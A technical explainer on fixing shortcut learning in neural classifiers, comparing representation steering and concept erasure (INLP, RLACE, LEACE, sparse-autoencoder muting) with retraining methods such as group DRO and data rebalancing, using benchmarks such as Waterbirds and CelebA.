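# Steering a Model's Representations or Retraining It: Two Ways to Fix Reliance on Spurious Features

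## What is a spurious feature, and how is a repair judged?

A spurious feature is a property that tends to occur with the right answer in a model's training data but does not determine it. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so an image classifier can do well on cows by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The core feature is the property that does determine the answer, in this case the animal itself. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call it shortcut learning when a network learns to predict from a spurious feature instead of the core one. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at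 others.

The same failure has several other names, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic). In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that the communities that use these names mostly cite only themselves.

A repair either leaves the trained model as it is and changes its internal activations while it runs, or retrains all or part of it. Much of the evidence on both approaches comes from a few public datasets, and the best known is about birds.

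### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

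A group is the set of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) list the same sizes for them:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
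| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

On data with the training proportions, a classifier that ignores the bird and answers from the background alone gets 95.0% right, but it is wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. A classifier that gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right reaches 98.8%. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out more generally that a test error of 1% could mean that a classifier gets every example of some minority group wrong.

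Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a common image network, ResNet-50. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, even though it classified every training image correctly. A network this large can memorize a few dozen exceptions, so it could fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to classify new ones reliably.

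Most of the shortfall in accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds comes from the correlation between bird and background, though some difficulty in recognizing birds such as waterbirds on land remains without it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same kind of network on versions of the dataset with different degrees of correlation. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.9% with no correlation, 73.8% with the usual 95%, and 38.4% with 100%, where the training data held no exceptions.

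They also had the network classify the background instead of the bird. The bird then became the shortcut, and accuracy on the worst group was 77.4%, compared with 93.2% for a network trained on balanced data. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task, not on the feature itself.

Ordinary tests miss this because researchers usually split the available data at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain the same correlation. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes changed corners it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. No test on pictures with the original layout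 could have shown which rule the network had learned. This is why Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set.

### Average, average group and worst-group accuracy

Three summary figures recur in this literature, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

- **Average accuracy** weights each group by its share of the data. Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues weight the test results back to the training proportions, and Kirichenko and colleagues follow them.
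- **Average group accuracy** is the mean of the accuracies of all groups, each counted equally.
- **Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The background-only classifier scores 95.0%, 50% and 0% on these three measures. The classifier that fails only on waterbirds on land scores 98.8%, 75% and 0%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group scores 90% on all three, which is below both of the others on average accuracy but well above them on the other two measures.

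Delzer and Bender take average group accuracy as their main target, arguing that it requires no assumption about which group matters more. But a model can average 75% while getting every example in one group wrong, so worst-group accuracy is the more direct test of a repair meant to help that group.

It is also noisier, since it often rests on very few examples. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the smallest group has 180 test images. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.4 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two for one repair over another means little. Labeling errors add some noise too. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong.

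Worst-group accuracy before any repair also varies between experiments. For standard training on Waterbirds with the same type of network, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%. A repair's gain is therefore meaningful only when measured against the unrepaired model in the same experiment.

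### The other benchmarks

Four more datasets come up repeatedly.

In **CelebA**, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

**MultiNLI.** Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. In the smallest of the six groups, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

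**CivilComments.** The task is to flag toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. The usual version comes from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) and has 450,000 comments and eight identities, such as "male". Classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention one of these identities. The correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds. In the training counts that Hill and colleagues give, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of harmless ones. Some researchers score 16 overlapping groups (toxic or not, for each identity), while others merge the identities into one feature and score four groups, so worst-group figures from different papers may not be comparable.

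Kirichenko and colleagues report standard training on all of these except ISIC, the skin-image dataset described below:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% |

**ISIC** is a collection of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that about half the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, show a colourful patch, such as a bandage, stuck to the skin. Their network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

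Unlike the others, ISIC is missing one group altogether. In the version that *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) uses, 8,349 of 17,881 benign images have patches (bandages) and none of the 2,513 malignant ones do. That paper added patches to malignant images to test for the shortcut. Without that step there are only three groups to score, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard networks lose accuracy on benign images without a patch. The more dangerous error is to call a cancer benign because there is a patch next to it. In *S²COPE* (2026), inserting a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that the classifier had previously got right. Filtering out training images with patches and retraining the classifier's final stage reduced this only to 59.9%.

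*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) suggests that a ranking of repairs from any one of these datasets is not very reliable. In published results that the paper re-examined, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. The paper proposes that a useful benchmark should make standard training fail on some group, separate good methods from bad ones, and agree with other benchmarks that are hard for the same reason.

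To check the last condition, they measured how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They trained one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group, then compared how well the two predicted the labels of the worst group. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, so it is positive where reweighting helps. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, which also fails the agreement test. A low worst-group score on MultiNLI may therefore have little to do with negation words, so results there deserve less weight as evidence about shortcuts.

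### A model with two numbers

A neural network classifier passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and that list is the layer's representation of the input. The last layer, called the head, computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the final representation by a weight and adding up the results. Training sets the weights in every layer, and they then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

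A toy version of Waterbirds makes the arithmetic visible. Let the final representation have just two numbers. The core number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious number is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The head computes

score = core + 2 × spurious

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative.

| Group | Representation (core, spurious) | Score | Answer |
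|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 3 | waterbird (right) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 | landbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 1 | waterbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | landbird (right) |

The toy model has perfect information about the bird but still makes the same predictions as the background-only classifier, because its head weights the background twice as heavily as the bird. When the groups appear in their training proportions, its accuracy is 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

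The weight of 2 is an assumption. If a real representation held a flawless core number like this one, we would expect standard training to rely on it. In practice, the core feature tends to be harder to compute than the spurious one, and networks tend to rely on whichever useful feature is simpler. Adding the контributions of bird and background is more realistic. Kirichenko and colleagues fed a Waterbirds network each bird without its background and each background without its bird, and found that the two scores summed to roughly the score for the full image. They also found that such networks often learn the core feature well but underuse it. The toy model keeps bird and background in separate numbers, while real representations may mix them, which matters for repairs.

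### Where to intervene, and what to ask of a repair

The waterbird on land scores −1 because of the −1 in its representation and the 2 in the head. A repair can change the activation before it reaches the head, or it can change the weight. Delzer and Bender sort repairs more finely, by whether they modify the dataset, the representations or the training objective. But a new dataset or objective affects the model only through further training, which changes weights, so these repairs count as weight changes. Some methods change both activations and weights, for example by removing a direction from the representation and then retraining the layers after it.

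Four criteria matter in comparing them.

**Worst-group accuracy** comes first, together with whatever average accuracy the repair gives up to get it.

A repair is judged partly by the **computing time and human labour** it requires. Many repairs need someone to label which group each example belongs to, and Delzer and Bender found this to be a serious obstacle in practice.

**Reversibility** is how easily one can recover the original model, if at all. It matters because a feature that is spurious for one task can be the core feature of another, as the background was when Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the roles of bird and background in Waterbirds.

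Worst-group accuracy partly measures **behaviour under distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. This holds even if waterbirds on land go from 1% of the images to 60%, as long as each group still contains the same kind of images. It may not hold for images of a new kind, such as a gull on a city street, or when there is a second spurious feature that wasn't used to define the groups.

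## How do steering and concept removal change a model as it runs?

In the toy model, setting the background number to zero before it reaches the head would raise the score of the waterbird on land from −1 to 1, correcting the answer without changing any trained weights.

Real networks usually spread information about the background over many activations. The methods below mostly assume that a background corresponds to a direction, which is a list of numbers, one per activation, giving the proportions in which the activations change when that background is present. If v is a direction scaled to length 1, the component of the representation x along v is the dot product v·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A repair finds v and then changes that component.

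### Finding the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference in means. For Waterbirds:

v = mean(waterbirds on water) − mean(waterbirds on land)

In the toy model, this difference is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which points along the background and has no bird component. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi apply this method to transformers that classify images or text in *No Training Wheels* (2025). At each layer, they subtract the mean activation of a class's underrepresented group from that of its overrepresented group. The method needs group labels for one class and no training.

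A **concept activation vector** comes from a classifier instead. A user collects some examples that have a property, such as stripes, and some that don't, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights serve as the direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method to measure how much a property influences a model's answers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) used these vectors to repair models. The user can pick the property after the model is trained, which is useful for shortcuts because people tend to discover them late. Each example needs to be labeled only as having the property or not, though the examples should come from a single class, for a reason given below.

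Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that classifier weights often point the wrong way, and propose a **pattern vector**:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here a is the list of activations and t is the label, which is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. For yes-or-no labels, the formula gives exactly the difference in means, so the choice is between the difference in means and the classifier weights.

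The direction in which a concept changes the activations can differ a lot from the weights of a classifier that detects it. Suppose a network has two activations, the first equal to water + brightness and the second to brightness alone. More water in an image changes only the first activation, so the direction of water is (1, 0). The difference in means between images with and without water gives this direction, provided that the two groups are equally bright on average. But a classifier detects water best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). Removing the direction (1, −1) from the representation doesn't remove the water, because both activations become brightness plus half of the water.

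The difference also appears in real networks. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added artifacts (spurious features that are either present or absent, such as a bandage) to images and compared the resulting change in a ResNet-18's activations with the estimated directions. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

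| Artifact | Examples used to estimate the direction | Pattern vector | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box in synthetic bird pictures | Existing images | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Green box in synthetic bird pictures | Same images with and without the box | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Light reflection in skin images | Existing images | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Light reflection in skin images | Same images with and without the reflection | 0.62 | 0.34 |

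The pattern vector is clearly better, but with ordinary data it is only a rough match. Pahde and colleagues point out that classifier weights are still better for deciding whether a property is present in a given image.

The choice of layer also matters, because networks tend to compute colours and edges in early layers and more abstract properties, such as "bandage", in later ones. Gupta and colleagues pick the layer by trying each candidate vector on a validation set. Delzer and Bender warn that finding the best layer can take a lot of tuning.

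### Why the examples should come from one class

Suppose someone ignored the class labels and compared all 1,241 Waterbirds training images with a water background to all 3,554 with a land background. About 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land backgrounds. In the toy model, the difference in means is then about (1.67, 2), so it reflects bird type almost as much as background. If you remove that direction, the unchanged head misclassifies all four groups.

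Delzer and Bender take all examples from one class because labels for the spurious feature correlate with the core feature, so a vector computed across classes points along a mixture of the two. The problem also affects trained classifiers. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a grassland background partly from a cow's horns.

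When the comparison is within one class, the core feature is roughly the same on both sides and cancels out. Using equal numbers of examples from all four groups would also cancel it, but requires labels for every group, including the rare ones. The background may not have the same direction in both classes. When Gupta and colleagues removed separate vectors at each layer, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 78.2% with vectors from waterbirds and 84.0% with vectors from landbirds.

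### Adding, deleting or resetting a component

The most basic way to use a direction is to add a multiple of it to every representation, or subtract one:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Adding a fixed vector to the final representation changes every score by the same amount, because the head computes a weighted sum. This is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. In the toy model, the waterbird on land scores −1 and the landbird on water scores 1, so shifting both scores equally cannot place the waterbird above the landbird. A shift in an earlier layer can have more complicated effects because the layers after it are nonlinear.

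**Directional ablation** removes the component along v altogether:

x′ = x − v(v·x)

This formula leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Gupta and colleagues use it, although they describe their method as subtracting a "bias vector". In a transformer, each image patch or word has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, so a later layer can restore what an earlier deletion removed. In their "single layer" version, they choose one layer's vector and delete its direction at every layer and position. In the "full" version, they use a separate vector for each layer and position. The method needs the same labels used to find the vector, plus any group labels the validation set requires.

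Deleting a component sets it to zero, and zero may be an odd value. In the toy model it happens to lie halfway between water and land. If a real network's images all had components between 5 and 7, zero would be unlike anything that the later layers had processed in training. **P-ClArC** (projective class artifact compensation), the method of Anders and colleagues, resets the component to a typical value instead:

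x′ = x − v(v·(x − z))

Here z is the mean activation of examples without the artifact. After the edit, every image has the same component along v as an average clean image. The method is intended for artifacts that occur in only one class, such as a watermark. If all other properties are perpendicular to v, as the method assumes, clean images barely change, and the model treats images with the artifact as if they were clean. P-ClArC needs examples from one class with labels for the artifact.

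Waterbirds fits this design less well, because every photograph has some background and someone must decide arbitrarily which one counts as the artifact. If it is water, P-ClArC in effect gives every bird a land background, and the unchanged head then calls every bird a landbird. The toy model shows how much the type of edit matters:

| Group | No edit | Subtract (0, 1) | Delete (0, 1) | Reset to land (P-ClArC) | Delete the mixed direction (1.67, 2) |
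|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 (wrong) | −0.07 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −3 (wrong) | 1 | −1 (wrong) | −0.73 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.73 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −3 | −5 | −1 | −3 | 0.07 (wrong) |

Changing the threshold from 0 to −2 would make every answer in the P-ClArC column right. Delzer and Bender note that whether the model needs such fine-tuning after the projection depends on the decision boundary it has learned. Fine-tuning should change only the layers after the projection, because earlier layers could start to encode the artifact along a different direction, which the projection would miss.

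For a linear classifier, Anders and colleagues show that P-ClArC is equivalent to a change of weights. If the head has weights w and a constant term b, the projection gives the same scores as a head with

w′ = w − v(v·w) and b′ = b + (v·w)(v·z)

In the toy model, this turns the weights (1, 2) into (1, 0). Removing a direction from the final representation therefore has the same effect as editing the head. This edit computes the new weights by subtraction, whereas retraining the head fits them to new data.

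### Removing every linear trace of a property

In the example of water and brightness, removing the classifier's direction left half of the water behind. A new classifier could therefore still detect it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repetition. Their method, **iterative nullspace projection (INLP)**, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
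2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace. For a yes-or-no property, this means deleting the component along the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives the same output for every example.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

The projections multiply into a single matrix, P = Pₘ…P₁P₀, and the repaired representation is Px. Each round removes one dimension if the property is yes-or-no. In the water example, the second classifier would use the sum of the two activations. Deleting that too would leave nothing, so the brightness would be lost along with the water.

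In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy beforehand and 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, which they expected because the method only targets linear classifiers.

INLP needs a set of examples labeled for the property. Class labels also help, because a property that is unreadable across a whole dataset can still be readable within one class. For example, gender might be hidden across all professions but readable among nurses. For classification tasks, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class. They also retrain the head on the projected representations while keeping the rest of the network frozen, so in practice their method combines concept removal with some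 retraining.

The large number of rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less. However, INLP did better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words.

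**RLACE** (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for the best projection directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game between a linear predictor θ and a projection P that may delete k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here yₙ is the property label of example n. The predictor's weights θ change to reduce the loss, and the projection P changes to increase it. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, which makes the search awkward, so RLACE searches the Fantope, a larger set of matrices that contains the average of any two of its members. The algorithm alternates between a step for θ and a step for P, and after each step for P it replaces the matrix with the nearest one in the Fantope. RLACE needs only property labels, but the user has to choose k, ideally the smallest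 number that makes the predictor fail.

For least-squares regression the game has an exact solution, which explains why INLP can waste dimensions. Let X be the matrix of representations, centred on their mean, and y the list of labels. Deleting the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the representation and the property, is enough. INLP instead starts by deleting the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the water example, the covariance direction is (1, 0) and the regression direction is (1, −1), the same two candidates as before.

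### LEACE

**LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) needs no search. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of a property can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of that property. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over a set of examples is at least its loss at the set's mean. If images with water and images without it have the same mean activations, the predictor can't do better than it would if every image had those activations. It would then make the same prediction for every image, so it can't beat the best constant guess. The means are equal exactly when each activation has zero covariance with the property, so an eraser only has to remove that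 covariance.

Many edits would do this. Among all linear edits, with or without a constant shift, LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The symbols work as follows, from right to left:

- μ is the mean representation over all examples.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
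- P projects onto the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the property.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The result is the part of x that carries linear information about the property, and the formula subtracts it.

For a yes-or-no property, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates. The formula then becomes much simpler. If d is the difference in means and the covariance matrix Σ of the representations has an inverse,

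r(x) = x − d × [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d]

The fraction measures how much of the property x contains, using the weights of a least-squares classifier, Σ⁻¹d, which are good for detecting the property. LEACE then subtracts that amount along the difference in means, the pattern vector, which is good for removing it.

In the water example, the representation (water + brightness, brightness) becomes (average water + brightness, brightness). This removes all the variation in water and keeps the brightness in both activations. Directional ablation along (1, 0) would set the first activation to zero, which would also remove its brightness. So when activations are correlated, the usual perpendicular projection is not the least disruptive way to remove a property.

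To remove information about parts of speech (18 categories) from the language model BERT, *LEACE* deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. In a test on gender, LEACE was also about 100 times faster than RLACE.

Concept scrubbing applies the edit at every layer. It has to work through the layers in order, fitting LEACE at the first layer, editing the activations there, and running them through to the next layer before fitting again. Fitting all layers on the original model at once could fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers compute.

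LEACE needs property labels on the data used to fit it, but not when the model runs. Class labels are optional. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasing a property over a whole dataset from erasing it within each class, and without class labels LEACE guarantees only the first. If we fit LEACE to the toy model with all the Waterbirds training images, the average representation is the same for both backgrounds. But among waterbirds alone, the first number is −0.24 on water and 1.43 on land, so a linear classifier given only waterbirds could identify the background perfectly.

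The guarantee has two other limits. Nonlinear layers after the edit may still recover the property. Also, even when the means are equal, some linear scores can still rank examples by the property better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes.

Retraining the head after erasure can also bring back some of the unwanted behaviour. The LEACE paper tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, and measured the gap between men and women in how often it recognized a profession correctly. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158.

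Other methods use the class labels to protect the core feature. SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, gives the same linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the representation and the class label. **Joint subspace estimation**, from Holstege and colleagues, trains two linear classifiers together, one for the bird and one for the background, and forces their weights to be perpendicular. It repeats this to find more directions, uses statistical tests to decide when to stop, and removes only the background directions. A new linear classifier then learns the task from what remains. The method needs both labels for every example used in the fit, and it assumes that the two features, or at least large parts of them, occupy perpendicular parts of the representation.

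### Muting units in a sparse autoencoder

Another approach first splits the representation into many small pieces, then uses the labels only to choose among them. Individual activations work poorly as pieces because many respond to both core and spurious features, so switching them off would damage both. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that instead rewrites the representation as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any given image.

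Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, train one on the final representations of an image classifier. An encoder turns each representation x into unit activations h, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂. Training minimizes, on average over the images,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of |hⱼ| over all units j)

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second penalizes activity so that few units are active at a time. Neither term requires labels, and λ (0.7 in their experiments) sets the balance between them.

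The repair starts with a set of labelled images and a record of whether each one contains the spurious feature. It computes the correlation between that record and each unit's activation, sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, decodes, and passes the result to the frozen head. With a ResNet-50, as few as 25 labelled images per group were enough to improve worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and ISIC. Labelled images from one class can also be enough, such as benign skin lesions with and without bandages. This helps when a group is rare or missing, and it fits the rule about using examples from one class. On Waterbirds, the share of units set to zero made little difference until it passed 70%.

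Correlation finds units that track the spurious feature, but these units may have little effect on the answer. The alternative is to rank units by attribution, meaning their contribution to the class score. With a linear decoder and a linear head, unit j contributes exactly hⱼ(w·dⱼ), where hⱼ is the unit's activation, dⱼ is its decoder direction and w is the head's weights. Attribution alone would also pick out units for the core feature, since those should affect the score. Someone still has to identify which influential units represent the spurious background, using labels or the images that activate them.

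Muting a unit subtracts hⱼdⱼ from the reconstruction. This is a form of steering whose strength varies from image to image, and it leaves the reconstruction unchanged when the unit is inactive. The drawback is that the head now receives x̂, an imperfect copy of x, for every image.

### Correcting only the inputs that seem affected

P-ClArC and LEACE edit every input, including those without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that uses hurdles to recognize horses. The direction for hurdles may overlap with the one for stripes, so removing it from every picture could make it harder to tell zebras from horses. Their method, **Reactive ClArC**, first checks which known artifacts need correcting in the current input. If there are none, the representation stays as it is. Otherwise,

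x′ = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z)

The columns of V are the directions of the artifacts to be corrected, and z is the mean of examples that have none of them. With a single artifact, this is the P-ClArC formula. The model runs once as usual, and then the check runs. If the check finds something, the layers after the edit run a second time.

The check might use the predicted class, a detector for the artifact, or an attribution method that shows whether the artifact influenced this prediction. It might also compare the input with clusters of earlier predictions that the model reached through a known faulty strategy, or a human expert might decide. Bareeva and colleagues tested the predicted class and the artifact detector.

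Checking the predicted class requires both the artifact labels used to find the directions and a list of the classes associated with each artifact. In the skin images, bandages are associated with a class of harmless moles, so the correction for bandages would run only when the model predicts that class. The correction would then apply to cancers that the model misclassifies as harmless because of a bandage, but not to cancers it already identifies as cancer.

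A detector also requires a separate yes-or-no classifier for each artifact, with labelled examples to train it. Ordinary classifier weights are well suited to detection, even though they are a poor choice for removal. The repair can then be no more reliable than the detector, because a bandage that the detector misses stays in the representation and can still mislead the head. Bareeva and colleagues note that the same kind of check could also control when to apply LEACE or INLP.

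## How do last-layer retraining, group-robust training and rebalancing work?

Standard training can neglect a small group, such as waterbirds on land, because the group adds little to the average loss. Retraining methods make errors on the group count for more, either by changing the training objective or by changing the mix of examples. Some retrain the whole network, and others retrain only its last layer.

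### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ, max over g, of the average loss on group g

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups, since no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group. The method needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model can classify a new image without one.

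The training algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, take an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups start at 25% each and η is 0.5, a large value that makes the effect easy to see. A waterbird on land with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to 48%, while a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 raises its group's weight to 26%. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and changed the weights gradually instead.

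### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, its training loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that with the usual training settings, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" tests two kinds. One is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, set to 10,000 times the default strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other is early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

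| Dataset | Regularization | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% |
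| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A strong regularization penalty made standard training worse on both image datasets. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and minimizing the average loss puts those errors in the rare groups, which group DRO prevents. The penalty didn't help the language model BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the loss was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the group's size:

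min over θ, max over g, of [average loss on group g + C/√n]

Here n is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that the user tunes on validation data. With C = 2, the best value found for Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training therefore treats the small group as the worse one until its loss is about 0.23 below that of the large group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. C = 4 was too high, and performance on landbirds on land began to decline. On CelebA, the adjustment added only 1.1 points to worst-group accuracy.

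### Dropping, repeating and reweighting

Data rebalancing sets how much each group counts before training. One method drops examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. Another repeats examples from the smaller groups by choosing a group at random and then an example from it. Reweighting keeps one copy of every example but multiplies its loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

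Repeating examples and reweighting them are equivalent on average, but neither is reliable in practice. When Hill and colleagues used these methods to balance groups in CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training, which did not happen when they dropped examples instead.

All three techniques can balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. But dropping examples to equalize the classes can discard the ones that matter most. In Waterbirds, it would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and Hill and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy there.

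Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with repeating, tuning regularization for both:

| Dataset | Standard training | Repeating to equal groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

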